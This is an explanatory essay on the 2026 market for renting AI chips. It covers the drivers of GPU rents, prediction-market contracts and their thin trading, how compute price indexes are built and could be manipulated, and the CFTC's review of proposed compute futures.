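| Stronger demand for AI | More | As planned or more | More, at the same or higher prices |
| Memory shortage | Fewer | Fewer almost everywhere | Fewer, at higher prices |
| Export rule | More outside the restricted country | Total about as planned, but fewer to that country | Little change in total |

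Companies meter and sell a model's work in tokens, which are fragments of text. Token sales help to separate demand for training models from demand for using them, since a rush to train new models would raise rents without a matching rise in token sales. The export row is also less certain than it looks, because if the forbidden chips end up in data centres elsewhere, the rule increases supply there as well as demand, and rents might not rise.

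Real events do not always fit the table. According to SemiAnalysis, the surge in demand for AI drove up the price of memory, fibre-optic cables, data-centre space and gas turbines. Someone who saw high prices for both memory and GPUs and blamed supply would therefore be wrong. The speed of a price change is a partial clue to its cause. Xing notes that a popular application can multiply demand tenfold within days, whereas a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build. A jump in GPU rents within a single week therefore probably comes from demand, unless a large owner has taken chips off the market.

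Token prices are the easiest of these measurements to obtain, and perhaps the least helpful. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* gives a daily blended price per million tokens. But Xing argues that providers often sell below cost to win customers, and that prices for equivalent tokens can differ more than tenfold. If so, chip rents could rise for months while token prices stayed flat. The number of tokens sold and the share of chips in use would be more informative, but customers mostly don't have the providers' figures for either. The CFTC has asked whether a listed futures contract would change companies' incentives to disclose them.

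Electricity is a further complication. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, calls it the most volatile variable input to GPU compute, and a site can run short of power while it still has spare chips. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) proposes a pricing system that would make the bottleneck visible. Leaving out network costs and a scaling factor, a customer's request would cost

energy used × (local electricity price + site-power charge) + GPU time × GPU-scarcity charge.

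The site-power charge is zero unless the site has reached its power limit, and the scarcity charge is zero unless GPUs have run out. If rental markets priced compute this way, much of the supply-side identification problem would disappear, but at present a renter normally sees only a single hourly price.

### An attempt to separate the causes

A rise in GPU prices might look like a boom in AI even when the new demand comes from cryptocurrency mining. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examines Pearl, a cryptocurrency project whose miners rented cheap GPUs on the marketplace Vast.ai. After new mining software appeared, the share of these GPUs in use rose from about 57% to 94%, and their median price rose by 38%. A researcher who rented 100 hours a month then paid $21 instead of $15.

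To find the miners' share of the increase, the study used H100s and H200s as a comparison group, since they cost too much for most miners. Rents for these chips rose by 15% over the same period, which the study attributes to general demand for AI. Subtracting this leaves 23 percentage points for mining. The calculation assumes that, without mining, rents for both kinds of chip would have risen by the same percentage. Prices had been stable for the previous six months, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it. Demand from students and hobbyists, who use cheap GPUs, could easily have diverged from demand from companies.

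The method works only if one cause affects something that the other does not. It could also measure the effect of an export rule that covered only some chips or countries. A general rise in demand for AI leaves no such group unaffected, so the method cannot isolate its effect, which is the one most people want to measure.

### The same hour buys a changing amount of AI

Even if demand were the only thing that moved rents, a GPU-hour would still be a poor unit of AI progress. What matters to someone training a model, or worrying about one, is the cost of a given capability:

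cost = rent per GPU-hour × computation required ÷ computation per GPU-hour.

New chips raise the last term. If a B200 did twice the work of an H100 at one and a half times the rent (invented figures), the same job would cost a quarter less despite the higher rent. The futures industry has a partial remedy. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a Standardized Compute Unit, equal to one H100 working for an hour at a common numerical precision. Preset ratios convert other chips into this unit. But a newer chip's advantage varies from task to task, so a ratio that is right for one kind of work can be wrong for another.

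Ageing also distorts a forward curve. Suppose H100s rent for $2.75 today and the forward price for a year ahead is $2.20. Traders may expect compute to become plentiful, or they may expect it to stay just as scarce while better chips make the H100 less attractive. Comparing curves for several chips would help, since general scarcity should move them together. But prices for different chips can diverge even in the short run. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that B200 rents rose by 4.7% in the last week of November while those of the costlier B300 fell by 5.7%. A change in demand for AI cannot fully explain both moves. A rise in the rent of an old chip is stronger evidence of scarcity than a rise for a new one, because ageing alone should have made the old chip cheaper.

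An algorithmic breakthrough that greatly advanced AI could raise the price of compute, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed for some task. If people then do the task less than twice as often as before, they need fewer GPU-hours and rents fall. If the lower cost leads them to do it five times as often, they need more GPU-hours and rents rise. Xing calls algorithmic efficiency the fastest-growing and least predictable of the factors behind token supply.

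The price of using a model of a given capability can move differently from the rent of a chip. Xing reports that the price of output from models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $1.50 two years later. Better model designs and faster chips account for some of this forty-fold drop and a price war for the rest, so the drop overstates technical progress. It is still far larger than the movements in H100 rents that traders were betting on in 2026.

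### What a training run costs

A training run on 10,000 H100s for 90 days uses

10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million GPU-hours.

At $1.70 an hour, roughly the rent that Kalshi's prices implied in March 2026, this costs $36.7 million. At $2.75 an hour, the rent they implied in August, it costs $59.4 million, or 62% more. The extra $22.7 million is a serious matter for a company deciding whether to start.

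If the company's engineers had found a way between March and August to reach the same result with half the computation, the run would have needed 10.8 million GPU-hours and cost $29.7 million in August. That is 19% less than in March, even though the price of compute had risen 62%. A government that relied on the rental price alone to judge how many organisations could afford such a run would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the change in its cost.

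These totals are also rough because they leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and because they apply the hourly price of single chips to a different product, 10,000 chips wired together for three months. They also depend on which price is used. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $3.53, which would raise the cost of the run from $59.2 million to $76.2 million.

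### Do the largest laboratories pay the spot price?

Two days after Kalshi launched its forward curves, Smalera (2026) argued on an investment site that they price "the wrong companies", because the best-known private AI companies had signed contracts years earlier that removed them from the spot market. If so, the spot price reflects what start-ups and universities pay, and reveals little about the laboratories whose plans matter most.

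The CFTC similarly takes the preliminary view that, in the market as a whole, private two-party agreements carry most of the economic value and the parties seldom disclose the terms. Some of these deals are known by name, such as the lease between xAI and Anthropic at the Colossus data centre, which *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) lists among its sources of market context. Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, a map of spending on AI, shows contracts ranging from $22 billion to $1.4 trillion, all far larger than a $59 million training run.

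A fixed contract determines what a laboratory pays for an hour of compute, but not what that hour is worth to it. Suppose a laboratory has locked in H100s at $1.70 an hour and could sublet them at $2.75. Every hour it spends on its own training then costs it $2.75 in lost income. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) applies this reasoning to the large cloud companies that both rent out chips and develop AI. They should keep using chips themselves until the last hour is worth no more than the rent it would fetch. The rent therefore measures scarcity at the margin, even for companies that never pay it. For laboratories that only train models, the paper treats the rent as a likely lower bound on what an hour is worth.

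This is right in principle, but it depends on whether the laboratory can resell its hours. Its contract may forbid subletting, or it may not want to supply a competitor. If it could buy extra hours at $2.75 or sell spare ones at $1.50, and it does neither, its last hour could be worth anything between those prices to the laboratory.

Long-term contracts also make the spot price more volatile. If they cover 95% of all compute, only 5% is left for the spot market. If total demand then rises by 1% and contract holders give up none of their chips, the whole increase goes to the spot market, where demand rises by 20%. A large swing in the spot price may therefore reflect only a small change in overall AI use.

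How useful the spot price is depends on the reader. It reflects the costs of smaller buyers, such as the university team with $200,000. A lender whose borrower rents out chips for years at a time would learn more from the rates on long contracts, and SemiAnalysis has begun publishing an index of one-year H100 rents. A government concerned with the largest training runs would have to ask the laboratories or their suppliers how many chips the laboratories have and what they are using them for.

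## What trading in GPU rental contracts has shown

Small renters such as the university team do pay the spot price, and since early 2026 they have been able to look up what traders expect it to be. Polymarket ran a contract from 2 February on whether an H100 index would fall to $1.50 or less by the end of April, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records. That contract settled on an index from Silicon Data, but Polymarket later switched to Ornn's index, which Kalshi also uses. Kalshi's H100 contracts were trading by March. In July, Kalshi launched forward curves for the B200, the H200 and the older A100, and on 1 August it opened contracts on memory prices. DeFi Rate reports that later that month Polymarket's US arm filed to list contracts on Ornn's token price indexes and on five chips, including the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

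Albergotti and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* that the US government ordered Kalshi in September to withdraw its compute price tracker on national security grounds. Bulusu (2026) reported in *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* that Kalshi was still arguing for separate H100, H200 and B200 contracts on 21 October.

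The contracts come in several designs:

| Design | Example | When "yes" pays |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | H100 on 10 April 2026 | The index is above $1.7717 at the close that day |
| Monthly average | H200 in August 2026 | The average hourly rent for the month is above $5 |
| Year-end range | B200 at the end of 2026 | The index finishes the year inside a stated range |
| Touch | H100 by 31 May 2026 | The index falls to $2.50 or lower on any day before the deadline |

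A touch contract on rent falling below $2.50 pays "yes" if the index dips below that level at any point before the contract expires, even if it later recovers. A price with no trend is about twice as likely to touch a level at some point as to finish beyond it. For such a price, a touch contract trading at 40 cents implies that traders see about a 20% chance of the rent finishing below $2.50, not 40%.

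### From a ladder of prices to a forward curve

Traders use the word "ladder" for a set of thresholds for the same chip and date. Here is a ladder for the average H200 rent in August 2026. The 30-cent price at the $5 threshold was the real price on 6 August, and the other prices are invented.

| Threshold | Price of "yes" | Range just below it | Implied chance of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 95¢ | Under $4.00 | 5% |
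| $4.50 | 75¢ | $4.00 to $4.50 | 20% |
| $5.00 | 30¢ | $4.50 to $5.00 | 45% |
| $5.50 | 10¢ | $5.00 to $5.50 | 20% |
| $6.00 | 2¢ | $5.50 to $6.00 | 8% |

The remaining 2% is the chance of a rent above $6. The last column comes from subtracting neighbouring prices. For example, a 75% chance of a rent above $4.50 and a 30% chance of one above $5 imply a 45% chance of a rent between $4.50 and $5. Polymarket's year-end contracts don't require this subtraction, because each one pays if the rent falls within a given range.

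The median is the rent that August's average is as likely to exceed as not. It must lie between $4.50 and $5. If the chance falls evenly between those two thresholds, the median is

4.50 + 0.50 × (75 − 50) / (75 − 30) ≈ $4.78.

For the mean, assume that the rent falls at the midpoint of whichever range it lands in, and give the open-ended ranges midpoints of $3.75 and $6.25. The rent then starts at $3.75 and gains 50 cents for every threshold it clears, so the mean is

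3.75 + 0.50 × (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.02) = $4.81.

That is one point on a forward curve, and repeating the calculation for other months gives the rest. Kalshi's algorithm also has to combine weekly contracts, which depend on the price on a single day, with monthly contracts, which depend on the month's average. If the rental price rose steadily from $4.60 to $5.40 during a month, the monthly contracts would settle at $5.00 and the last weekly ones at nearly $5.40.

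Under the formula for the mean, a 20-cent error in one contract's price moves the mean by 10 cents when thresholds are 50 cents apart. Nobody can trade the curve itself, but Kalshi offers it as a reference price for private deals, according to Markets Media. In a deal covering a million GPU-hours, 10 cents is worth $100,000 to one side or the other, which may be far more than it costs to move the price of a rarely traded contract.

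In a busy market, traders would correct some of these errors without knowing anything about chips. Suppose "above $5" cost 80 cents while "above $4.50" cost 75. Anyone could buy "yes" on the lower threshold and "no" on the higher one for 95 cents in total, and at least one of the two would pay $1 whatever the rent was.

Quiet markets tend to leave gaps in price histories. Armani (2026), in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, built a price history from Kalshi's ladders of price thresholds, using only the thresholds that had traded. In some weeks, too few had traded to estimate a price. A ladder's thresholds can also be too far from the price traders expect. In early March, Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H100 compute on Mar 31, 2026* showed "above $1.47" and "above $1.48" at 99 cents and "above $1.49" at 95 cents. Traders were nearly sure that the rent would exceed $1.49,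 but these three prices didn't show by how much. In the second week of April, the threshold for Kalshi's weekly contract was $1.7717.

### What the chips rented for in 2026

Rents rose steeply in the spring, and the newer the chip, the more they rose. The venture investor Tunguz recorded a 114% rise in Ornn's B200 index over six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Over the same period its lead over the H200 widened from 28 cents to $1.80. The H100 index peaked at $2.94 on 25 May, according to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. Together with Armani's summer readings, these figures give a rough history:

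| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | about $1.70 | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| Late April | | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| 25 May | $2.94 | | |
| 20 July | | about $4.99 | about $7.09 |
| Mid-August | about $2.75 | $4.99 | $6.17 |
| Mid-October | $2.74 | | |

Most of these figures are readings of Ornn's index or are calculated from Tunguz's price gaps and Armani's percentage changes. The H100 figures for March and August are the rents implied by Kalshi's prices, and the October figure is the transaction-based one EconoTimes reported. The H100's rent in October was almost exactly what it had been in August.

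The sources disagree on the size of the spring rise. Armani puts the H100's increase since March at roughly 55%, although the rounded figures of $1.70 and $2.75 give 62%. For the B200 and H200, the stated increase is nearer 80%, but the table gives 167% and 146%. The most likely explanation is that the figures use different starting dates. An 80% rise to $6.17 implies a starting price of about $3.43, which the B200 index would have passed partway through its spring climb.

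Reports of H100 rents in July differ far more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found advertised rates on 20 July from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. Ornn's index was probably between $2.68 and $2.94 at the time, because it fell 3% to 9% after its May peak and Kalshi's prices implied $2.75 in August. Neither end of the advertised range is therefore a good guide to the rent on which contracts settle. The figure of "near $1.80" that Leodex attributes to recent prediction-market trading is not a good guide either, since it fits early April but not late May. Struct lists a Polymarket contract on whether the index would fall to $3.00 or lower during May. If $2.94 really was the index's record high, the index had never been above $3.00, and the contract's outcome was known before anyone traded it.

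Rates for one-year H100 contracts moved differently from spot rents, rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by the compute vendor Akash Network. SemiAnalysis polls providers and customers, then checks their answers against actual deals. In March, customers were paying about 38% more for a year's commitment than the spot rent implied by Kalshi's prices. Some of that premium may have bought better-connected chips or guaranteed access to chips. But the customers who signed at $2.35 had also committed money to a price that proved closer to August's rent than an extrapolation from $1.70 would have been.

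Tunguz thinks that new models drive these rental prices, because every major release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 prices. If he is right, a contract on a model's release date would help forecast rental prices. But labs released models so often in this period that almost any jump would have come close to a release.

### How little money stands behind the prices

In late July 2026, Denk and Shehdula of the data firm Allium compared trading on Kalshi and Polymarket. Roberts quotes their totals as $4.4 million on Kalshi up to 27 July and $285,000 on Polymarket. Kalshi's trading since early March averaged about $30,000 a day across all chips and dates. By comparison, Roberts reports that oil futures trade $70 billion a day. Polymarket's total may leave out its first H100 contract, which settled on Silicon Data's index, because Allium describes only contracts that settle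 on Ornn's. The H100 contract alone drew $120,000 from 173 traders.

The roughly 517,000 contracts still open on Kalshi could pay out at most $517,000, less than 1% of the cost of the $59 million training run in the last section. Traders on Polymarket held about 130,000 contracts, backed by $125,000 in cash. There was no large inflow of new money in August. According to Emily Nicolle's Bloomberg column of 25 August, carried by Advisor Perspectives, the month's busiest compute market stood at slightly over $100,000 on Kalshi and about half that on Polymarket.

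Despite these totals, a single contract can attract very little money. One on whether the H200 index would be at least $7.00 on 30 June drew about $2,000 from 39 people, according to Struct. Its sixteen most recent trades were for five contracts each, worth around 30 cents per trade. At one point the price rose from about 3 cents to 6.4 cents with a 33-cent purchase, which doubled the implied chance of the index reaching that level. Struct also records a contract on whether the H100 index would fall to $2.50 in May, which drew $46 from five people.

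Similar jumps happened on Kalshi. On 6 April the market's estimate of the chance that the H100 rental price would finish the week above $1.7717 went from 3% to 45%, and Octagon AI, a service that analyses Kalshi's markets, found no news to explain it. The 3% may well have been the odd price, because the chance that a rental price will be slightly higher in a few days is usually close to 50%. An estimate as low as 3% required either very good information or an old order that a trader had not updated.

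A wide bid-ask spread has the same effect even without a trade. Suppose the best bid on a B200 contract is 10 cents and the best offer is 87. The midpoint is 48.5 cents, which a website may well display as a 48.5% chance, though the two orders fit any probability between 10% and 87%. Well-priced neighbouring contracts on the ladder narrow the range somewhat, since "above $5" should not cost more than "above $4.50".

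Contracts that might explain a change in rents are traded even less. A good forecast of memory prices would help show whether rents were rising because of a memory shortage or a boom in demand. By Armani's count, people traded $13,000 of Kalshi's memory contracts in the first two and a half weeks. In one week of August, people traded $7.16 billion of contracts tied to memory and storage companies on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. So traders are willing to bet on memory, but they prefer betting on the companies to betting on memory prices. A Kalshi contract on the average price of an OpenAI token also had almost no trading, according to Nicolle.

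Nicolle suspects that the product is wrong for its audience. Most customers of these venues are private individuals who would rather bet on sport, and the AI price that affects them is a monthly subscription rather than the hourly rent of an H200. Businesses that do care about GPU rents can protect themselves by buying capacity in advance, and AI companies have mostly locked in supplies and prices this way, according to Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026). Roberts recalls that a futures market for California almond growers failed for a related reason, because the industry could not agree on a standard product and too few speculators took part.

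The rules also discourage some of the people with the most useful knowledge from trading. Robinhood's terms for the March contract bar anyone who holds "material, non-public information" about the rent. The broker who learned early that a chip delivery would be late might not be allowed to trade, even though such trades were supposed to bring that knowledge into the price. These rules protect ordinary traders from losing money to insiders, which may attract more of them, but they leave the market to people who study public data.

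The prices could still have been right, because a few careful traders can price a contract well. Kalshi's head of research, Nicole Kagan, told Roberts that Kalshi's speed in creating markets would give it a data advantage. The quality of the data is a separate question, and there is a simple standard for judging it.

### Do the prices beat a forecast of no change?

The simplest forecast of next month's GPU rental price is today's price. Economists use such no-change forecasts as a benchmark because they take no effort and are surprisingly hard to beat for many prices. A forward curve that is no more accurate adds nothing to the current prices on Ornn's dashboard. The curves that Kalshi had published by early August were similar to a no-change forecast, and Roberts describes them as suggesting a fairly constant cost of compute.

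Denk and Shehdula tested whether the early markets were predicting final rents or mainly following current ones. They found that two days before a Kalshi contract closed, the rent implied by its price typically differed from the rent on which it settled by about 10%, a figure Nicolle reports as the median.

An error of 10% is large for a forecast made two days before a contract ends, even in a new market for something so volatile. In the six weeks when the B200 index rose by 114%, it gained an average of 1.8% a day, so someone who used the current index as their forecast two days before the end of a contract would have been about 4% too low. From 20 July to 17 August the index fell by 13%, and the same method would have been about 1% too high. Prices fluctuate around such trends, so the errors would have been larger on some days. But for this method to do as badly as the market did, the index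 would have had to move by more than 10% within two days about half the time. On this evidence, a renter would have done better to rely on the current index than on Kalshi's prices.

An error of that size would be even stranger in a contract on a monthly average, because most of the month's prices are already known as the month ends. Suppose the H200 has averaged $4.90 over the first 29 days of August. Its price would have to average more than $6.45 over the last two days to bring the month's average above $5. Any trader could easily calculate this and see that "yes" was nearly worthless.

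The traders' beliefs may not account for all of the error. If the thresholds on a ladder are 50 cents apart and everyone knows that the rent will be $4.55, the prices will show only that it is between $4.50 and $5. A reading taken at the midpoint, $4.75, is then 4% too high even though nobody has made a mistake. Some errors probably also come from old prices on contracts that last traded days earlier. Better-spaced thresholds and more frequent trading would fix both problems, but until then they affect anyone who uses the curve.

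A no-change forecast is easier to beat over longer periods. In March, it would have put August's H100 rent at about $1.70, more than a third too low. A market forecast of even half the rise would have been useful to the university team, which could have rented early. But the March contracts ran for only a few weeks, so none covered August. From August to October, though, a no-change forecast of the H100 rent would have been almost perfect.

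Polymarket's year-end contracts offer a fairer test, since in August they had more than four months to run and their prices clearly differed from a no-change forecast. On 17 August the B200 index was at $6.17, and traders put the chance that it would finish the year below $6.00 at 65%, according to Armani. The H200 index was at $4.99, and they put the chance that it would finish below $5.00 at 60%. A forecaster who thought rises and falls equally likely would have said about 50% for the H200 and slightly less for the B200, so traders expected a modest fall. They gave only a 5% chance to a B200 rent below $3.50, and that figure had never been above 13% since the market opened in July. Data-centre lenders want estimates like this, but their loans last for years and the contract ends in December.

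These forecasts can be scored when the contracts settle on the index for 31 December. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the B200 rent finishes below $6.00, the traders' 65% forecast will score 0.12, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. If it finishes higher, the traders' forecast will score 0.42, so one index value will decide whether the forecast looks good or bad. The score for the August contract on an H200 rent above $5 also depends on one index value. Its price of 30 cents, read as a 30% probability, would score 0.09 if the answer was "no" and 0.49 if it was "yes", and on 17 August the index was one cent below the threshold.

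How many contracts would it take to know? Imagine a market that is slightly informative: it gives 60% to events that do happen 60% of the time, while the no-change forecaster always says 50%. The market's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 on average, and luck will swing the difference by about 0.1 on each contract. For the advantage to stand out at twice its standard error, the contracts would have to number

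(2 × 0.098 / 0.01)² ≈ 384.

A market that could correctly give such events an 80% chance would need only about 28 contracts. So if traders in GPU contracts knew much more than the index shows, that would become clear fairly soon, but a small advantage could stay hidden for a long time. Rents for Kalshi's five chips tend to rise together when demand for AI surges, so contracts on them are not independent. If they were, one weekly contract per chip would produce the 384 needed in about a year and a half. If the rents moved in perfect step, the test would take more than seven years, and few people would still be renting H100s by the end of it.

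## How compute benchmarks are built and what governments have objected to

Whether traders in these contracts win or lose depends on an index. No single market shows the price of renting a chip, so someone has to collect prices, decide which ones count, and combine them into one number. On 17 August 2026 the H200 index was one cent below a $5 threshold, and a slightly different calculation could have put it above.

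Suppose four customers rent H100s on the same day (all figures invented):

| Deal | GPU-hours | Agreed rent | Seller's advertised rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | $2.40 | $3.50 |
| B | 20,000 | $2.70 | $3.00 |
| C | 20,000 | $2.90 | $3.00 |
| D | 10,000 | $3.40 | $3.50 |

Weighted by hours sold, the average price was $2.66 per GPU-hour, because one customer with a large discount bought half of the hours. The average across deals was $2.85, and the average advertised price was $3.25. The hour-weighted average is the relevant figure for a lender whose borrower sells in bulk, while a university team with no bargaining power may pay close to the advertised price.

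Ornn, whose index determines what Kalshi's contracts pay, bases that index on agreed rents. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, quotes the companies as saying the index is built "exclusively from printed transactions", meaning completed deals. BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* reports that data centres and their customers negotiate these prices and Ornn then adjusts them for differences in hardware. The newsletter Innermost Loop, whose author helped to found Ornn, adds that each type of chip has its own index and that Ornn weights prices by region. Futures on the index would settle on its volume-weighted average over the whole contract period, as electricity futures do.

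Silicon Data, whose indexes CME chose, starts with the prices at which chips are offered for rent. The guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* describes a daily figure based on tens of thousands of rental listings from cloud companies, brokers and marketplaces. Silicon Data filters out extreme prices and aims for the marginal clearing price, roughly the rent a customer pays for the last available chip. It tracks the largest cloud companies separately from "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips.

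Completed deals show what people paid, but there are fewer of them than listings, and outsiders can't check them. Anyone can look up listings, though perhaps nobody paid the advertised prices. In mid-October, the median advertised H100 rent was 29% above the transaction-based measure.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines posted prices with surveys of contract prices, and uses an average designed to resist jumps when the mix of sellers changes. For example, if the seller in deal D reported nothing one day, the volume-weighted average in the table would drop from $2.66 to $2.58 even though nobody had changed a price. CF Benchmarks' H100 index uses on-demand prices that its software can collect directly from approved sources.

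Even a perfect record of rental prices would not show how much computing power people had rented. Silicon Data found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can vary by as much as 38%, according to the AI news site Transformer. Clusters of identical chips differ in their networking and layout, so a renter may get considerably more work done in an hour on one than on another.

The publishers also have interests in the market they measure. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* lists CME Group among Silicon Data's investors, along with the trading firms DRW, Jump and Wintermute. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, notes that Ornn and Silicon Data both run GPU marketplaces. The owner of a marketplace can see real deals, which should improve an index, but also earns money from the trading. The Next Web points out that such arrangements are common in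 commodity benchmarks, and that Europe has had dedicated benchmark rules since the Libor scandal. Libor was an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates of what they paid to borrow, and some banks skewed their estimates to help their traders.

### What a large seller or buyer could do

A seller can move an index of listed prices by changing its own. If most of its customers pay negotiated rates, it loses little business by advertising higher ones. A filter would remove an H100 advertised at $30, but it would probably let through an 8% increase, which would raise the index by 2% if that seller had a quarter of the weight.

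Moving an index of completed deals requires a deal. Imagine that a trader holds futures that gain when the index rises, covering *N* GPU-hours. The index averages *V* GPU-hours of genuine rentals. The trader arranges an extra rental of *v* hours at *m* dollars above the going rate, which raises the index by

*m* × *v* / (*V* + *v*).

The futures gain *N* times that amount, and the overpriced rental wastes *m* × *v* dollars. The scheme is therefore profitable whenever the trader's position, *N*, is larger than the total volume of rentals behind the index, *V* + *v*.

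With the invented figures above, overpaying by $2 an hour for 10,000 hours costs an extra $20,000. That would be profitable for anyone holding more than about 150 of CME's planned contracts if the index covered only that day, or about 4,120 if it covered thirty such days. Averaging over a month therefore protects against this kind of manipulation, and a cap on the size of positions would add protection. In its August request for comment, the CFTC asked how to estimate the supply of compute so that it could judge whether such caps are needed.

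The calculation assumes that the trader loses the $20,000, which isn't true if both sides of the rental have the same owner. David Wender, a former trader quoted by Transformer, describes a subtler method, in which a cloud company reports a high GPU price and secretly discounts storage in the same package. Suppose the customer in deal A pays $2.90 per GPU-hour, including 50 cents for storage. If the seller instead bills $2.80 for the chip and 10 cents for storage, the customer pays the same total but the index rises by 20 cents. The seller has a motive to do this even if it never trades futures, because lenders value its chips by the rent they appear to earn.

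A dominant buyer could push the index down. A laboratory would benefit from this if it had sold futures or if the prices in its long contracts followed the index. It could buy its chips through private deals outside the index for a month, which would reduce demand in the market the index tracks. The CFTC worries about both sides, and asked what would stop a provider from steering capacity towards or away from a venue that feeds the index, or from declining to trade during the measurement period.

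Event contracts are exposed in a different way, because the entire payment depends on a single threshold. If the average rent is about to finish at $4.99, raising it by two cents is worth $50,000 to someone holding 50,000 "yes" contracts with a $5 threshold, but $1,460 to someone holding 100 futures. For now, Kalshi's best protection against this is the small size of its compute markets.

### The futures waiting for approval

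CME's market would be much larger if it attracted the customers CME hopes for. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, worth about $2,000 at $2.75 per GPU-hour, and settles in cash. Under the terms that CME Group published in August, trading in each monthly contract ends on the last business day of the month. The contracts cover 36 consecutive months, so a launch in October 2026 would have given the public a price for every month through September 2029. A customer who is not a member of the exchange would pay $5.50 to trade a contract electronically and $1.35 to settle it, which together come to just under a cent per GPU-hour. Someone hedging the 90-day training run on 10,000 chips described earlier would need about 29,600 contracts.

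Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced a rival plan in May for cash-settled futures on Ornn's index. ICE also plans a contract on a NativX index that adjusts compute prices for energy, according to Trading Technologies, a trading-software company. Architect Financial Technologies has applied to open a US exchange for compute futures and options, according to Markets Media (2026). Its head, Brett Harrison, is a former president of the US arm of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. Nodal is also seeking permission, according to Srinivasan.

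Sources disagree about which index Architect will use. Trading Technologies names Ornn's, while Transformer describes one from Architect's partner Compute Desk. The Compute Desk index draws on private rental deals, adjusted for location and configuration, and on offers. Architect plans perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the index. These contracts may suit traders, but they give no price for any particular date, so a lender could not use them directly to estimate rents in 2028.

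Having several indexes for the same chip also creates a problem for hedgers. If a company's rents follow Ornn's index and its futures follow Silicon Data's, it is still exposed to differences between the two, which traders call basis risk. The best possible hedge removes a share ρ² of the variance in the company's costs, where ρ is the correlation between changes in its rent and changes in the futures price. With a correlation of 0.9, the typical swing in costs falls by 56%. With 0.7 it falls by only 29%, which a finance director might reasonably consider too little to justify hedging.

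Kalshi argues for a separate contract on each chip because, as Bulusu reported it, the contracts cover different exposures across training, inference and the most advanced work. The alternative is a universal unit of compute into which every chip converts. Separate contracts fit each customer's costs more closely, and there was some evidence for them in the last week of November, when B200 and B300 rents moved in opposite directions. But they also divide the traders, so a market with barely enough participants for one contract won't have enough for five, and all five prices will be less reliable. If the aim is to learn about AI as a whole rather than to hedge one company's bill, the universal unit has more to recommend it, provided that people can agree on the conversion rates.

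### What the CFTC wanted to know

A US exchange can list a new contract by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law, or it can ask for approval first. Either way, the law forbids contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC's guidance on cash-settled contracts covers whether the settlement price is reliable, publicly available and timely, and whether the market behind it has enough trading.

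In August, the CFTC doubted that compute was ready for contracts that settle on its price. Its preliminary view was that compute prices are set mainly in opaque two-party deals, that dominant companies may have enough power to distort them, and that the industry has not agreed on a standard unit of compute. It asked whether any existing price series would pass its test, and what it should do if none did. It also asked whether it should permit a contract whose settlement price comes from data it cannot itself observe or verify.

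This last problem is hard to fix with better contract terms. Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer that the agency has no authority to supervise the technology companies whose prices and equipment these markets are based on. It can require an exchange to watch for suspicious futures trades, but the hidden storage discount would be on a cloud company's invoice.

In the same document, though, the agency argues in favor of futures, which it says would allow markets "to aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy", a phrase from Bandi's paper on compute pricing. It also cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could get access to computing power. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, went further in a statement that the law firm Willkie (2026)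 quotes: "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute." Selig cast the only recorded vote on the request.

The request appeared on 21 August and gave the public 60 days to respond, until 20 October, two weeks after CME's planned launch. The same day, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, was questioning the "long review" when Kalshi already offered a similar product.

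Duffy had a point, because the rule against easily manipulated contracts makes no exception for small ones, and Kalshi's contracts depend on the same kind of opaque rental market as CME's. But much less money is at risk on Kalshi. Its open GPU contracts in late July could have paid out little more than half a million dollars. Ten thousand CME contracts, a small number for a successful future, would cover about $20 million of compute, and a futures trader can lose more than the initial deposit. The CFTC could sensibly look harder at CME's product, but that doesn't explain why it had not asked its questions about indexes before Kalshi's contracts began trading.

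The request drew more than 100 responses. CME missed its October date, and the CFTC extended its review to 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). By early December, CME had not announced the start of trading.

### Why new futures often fail

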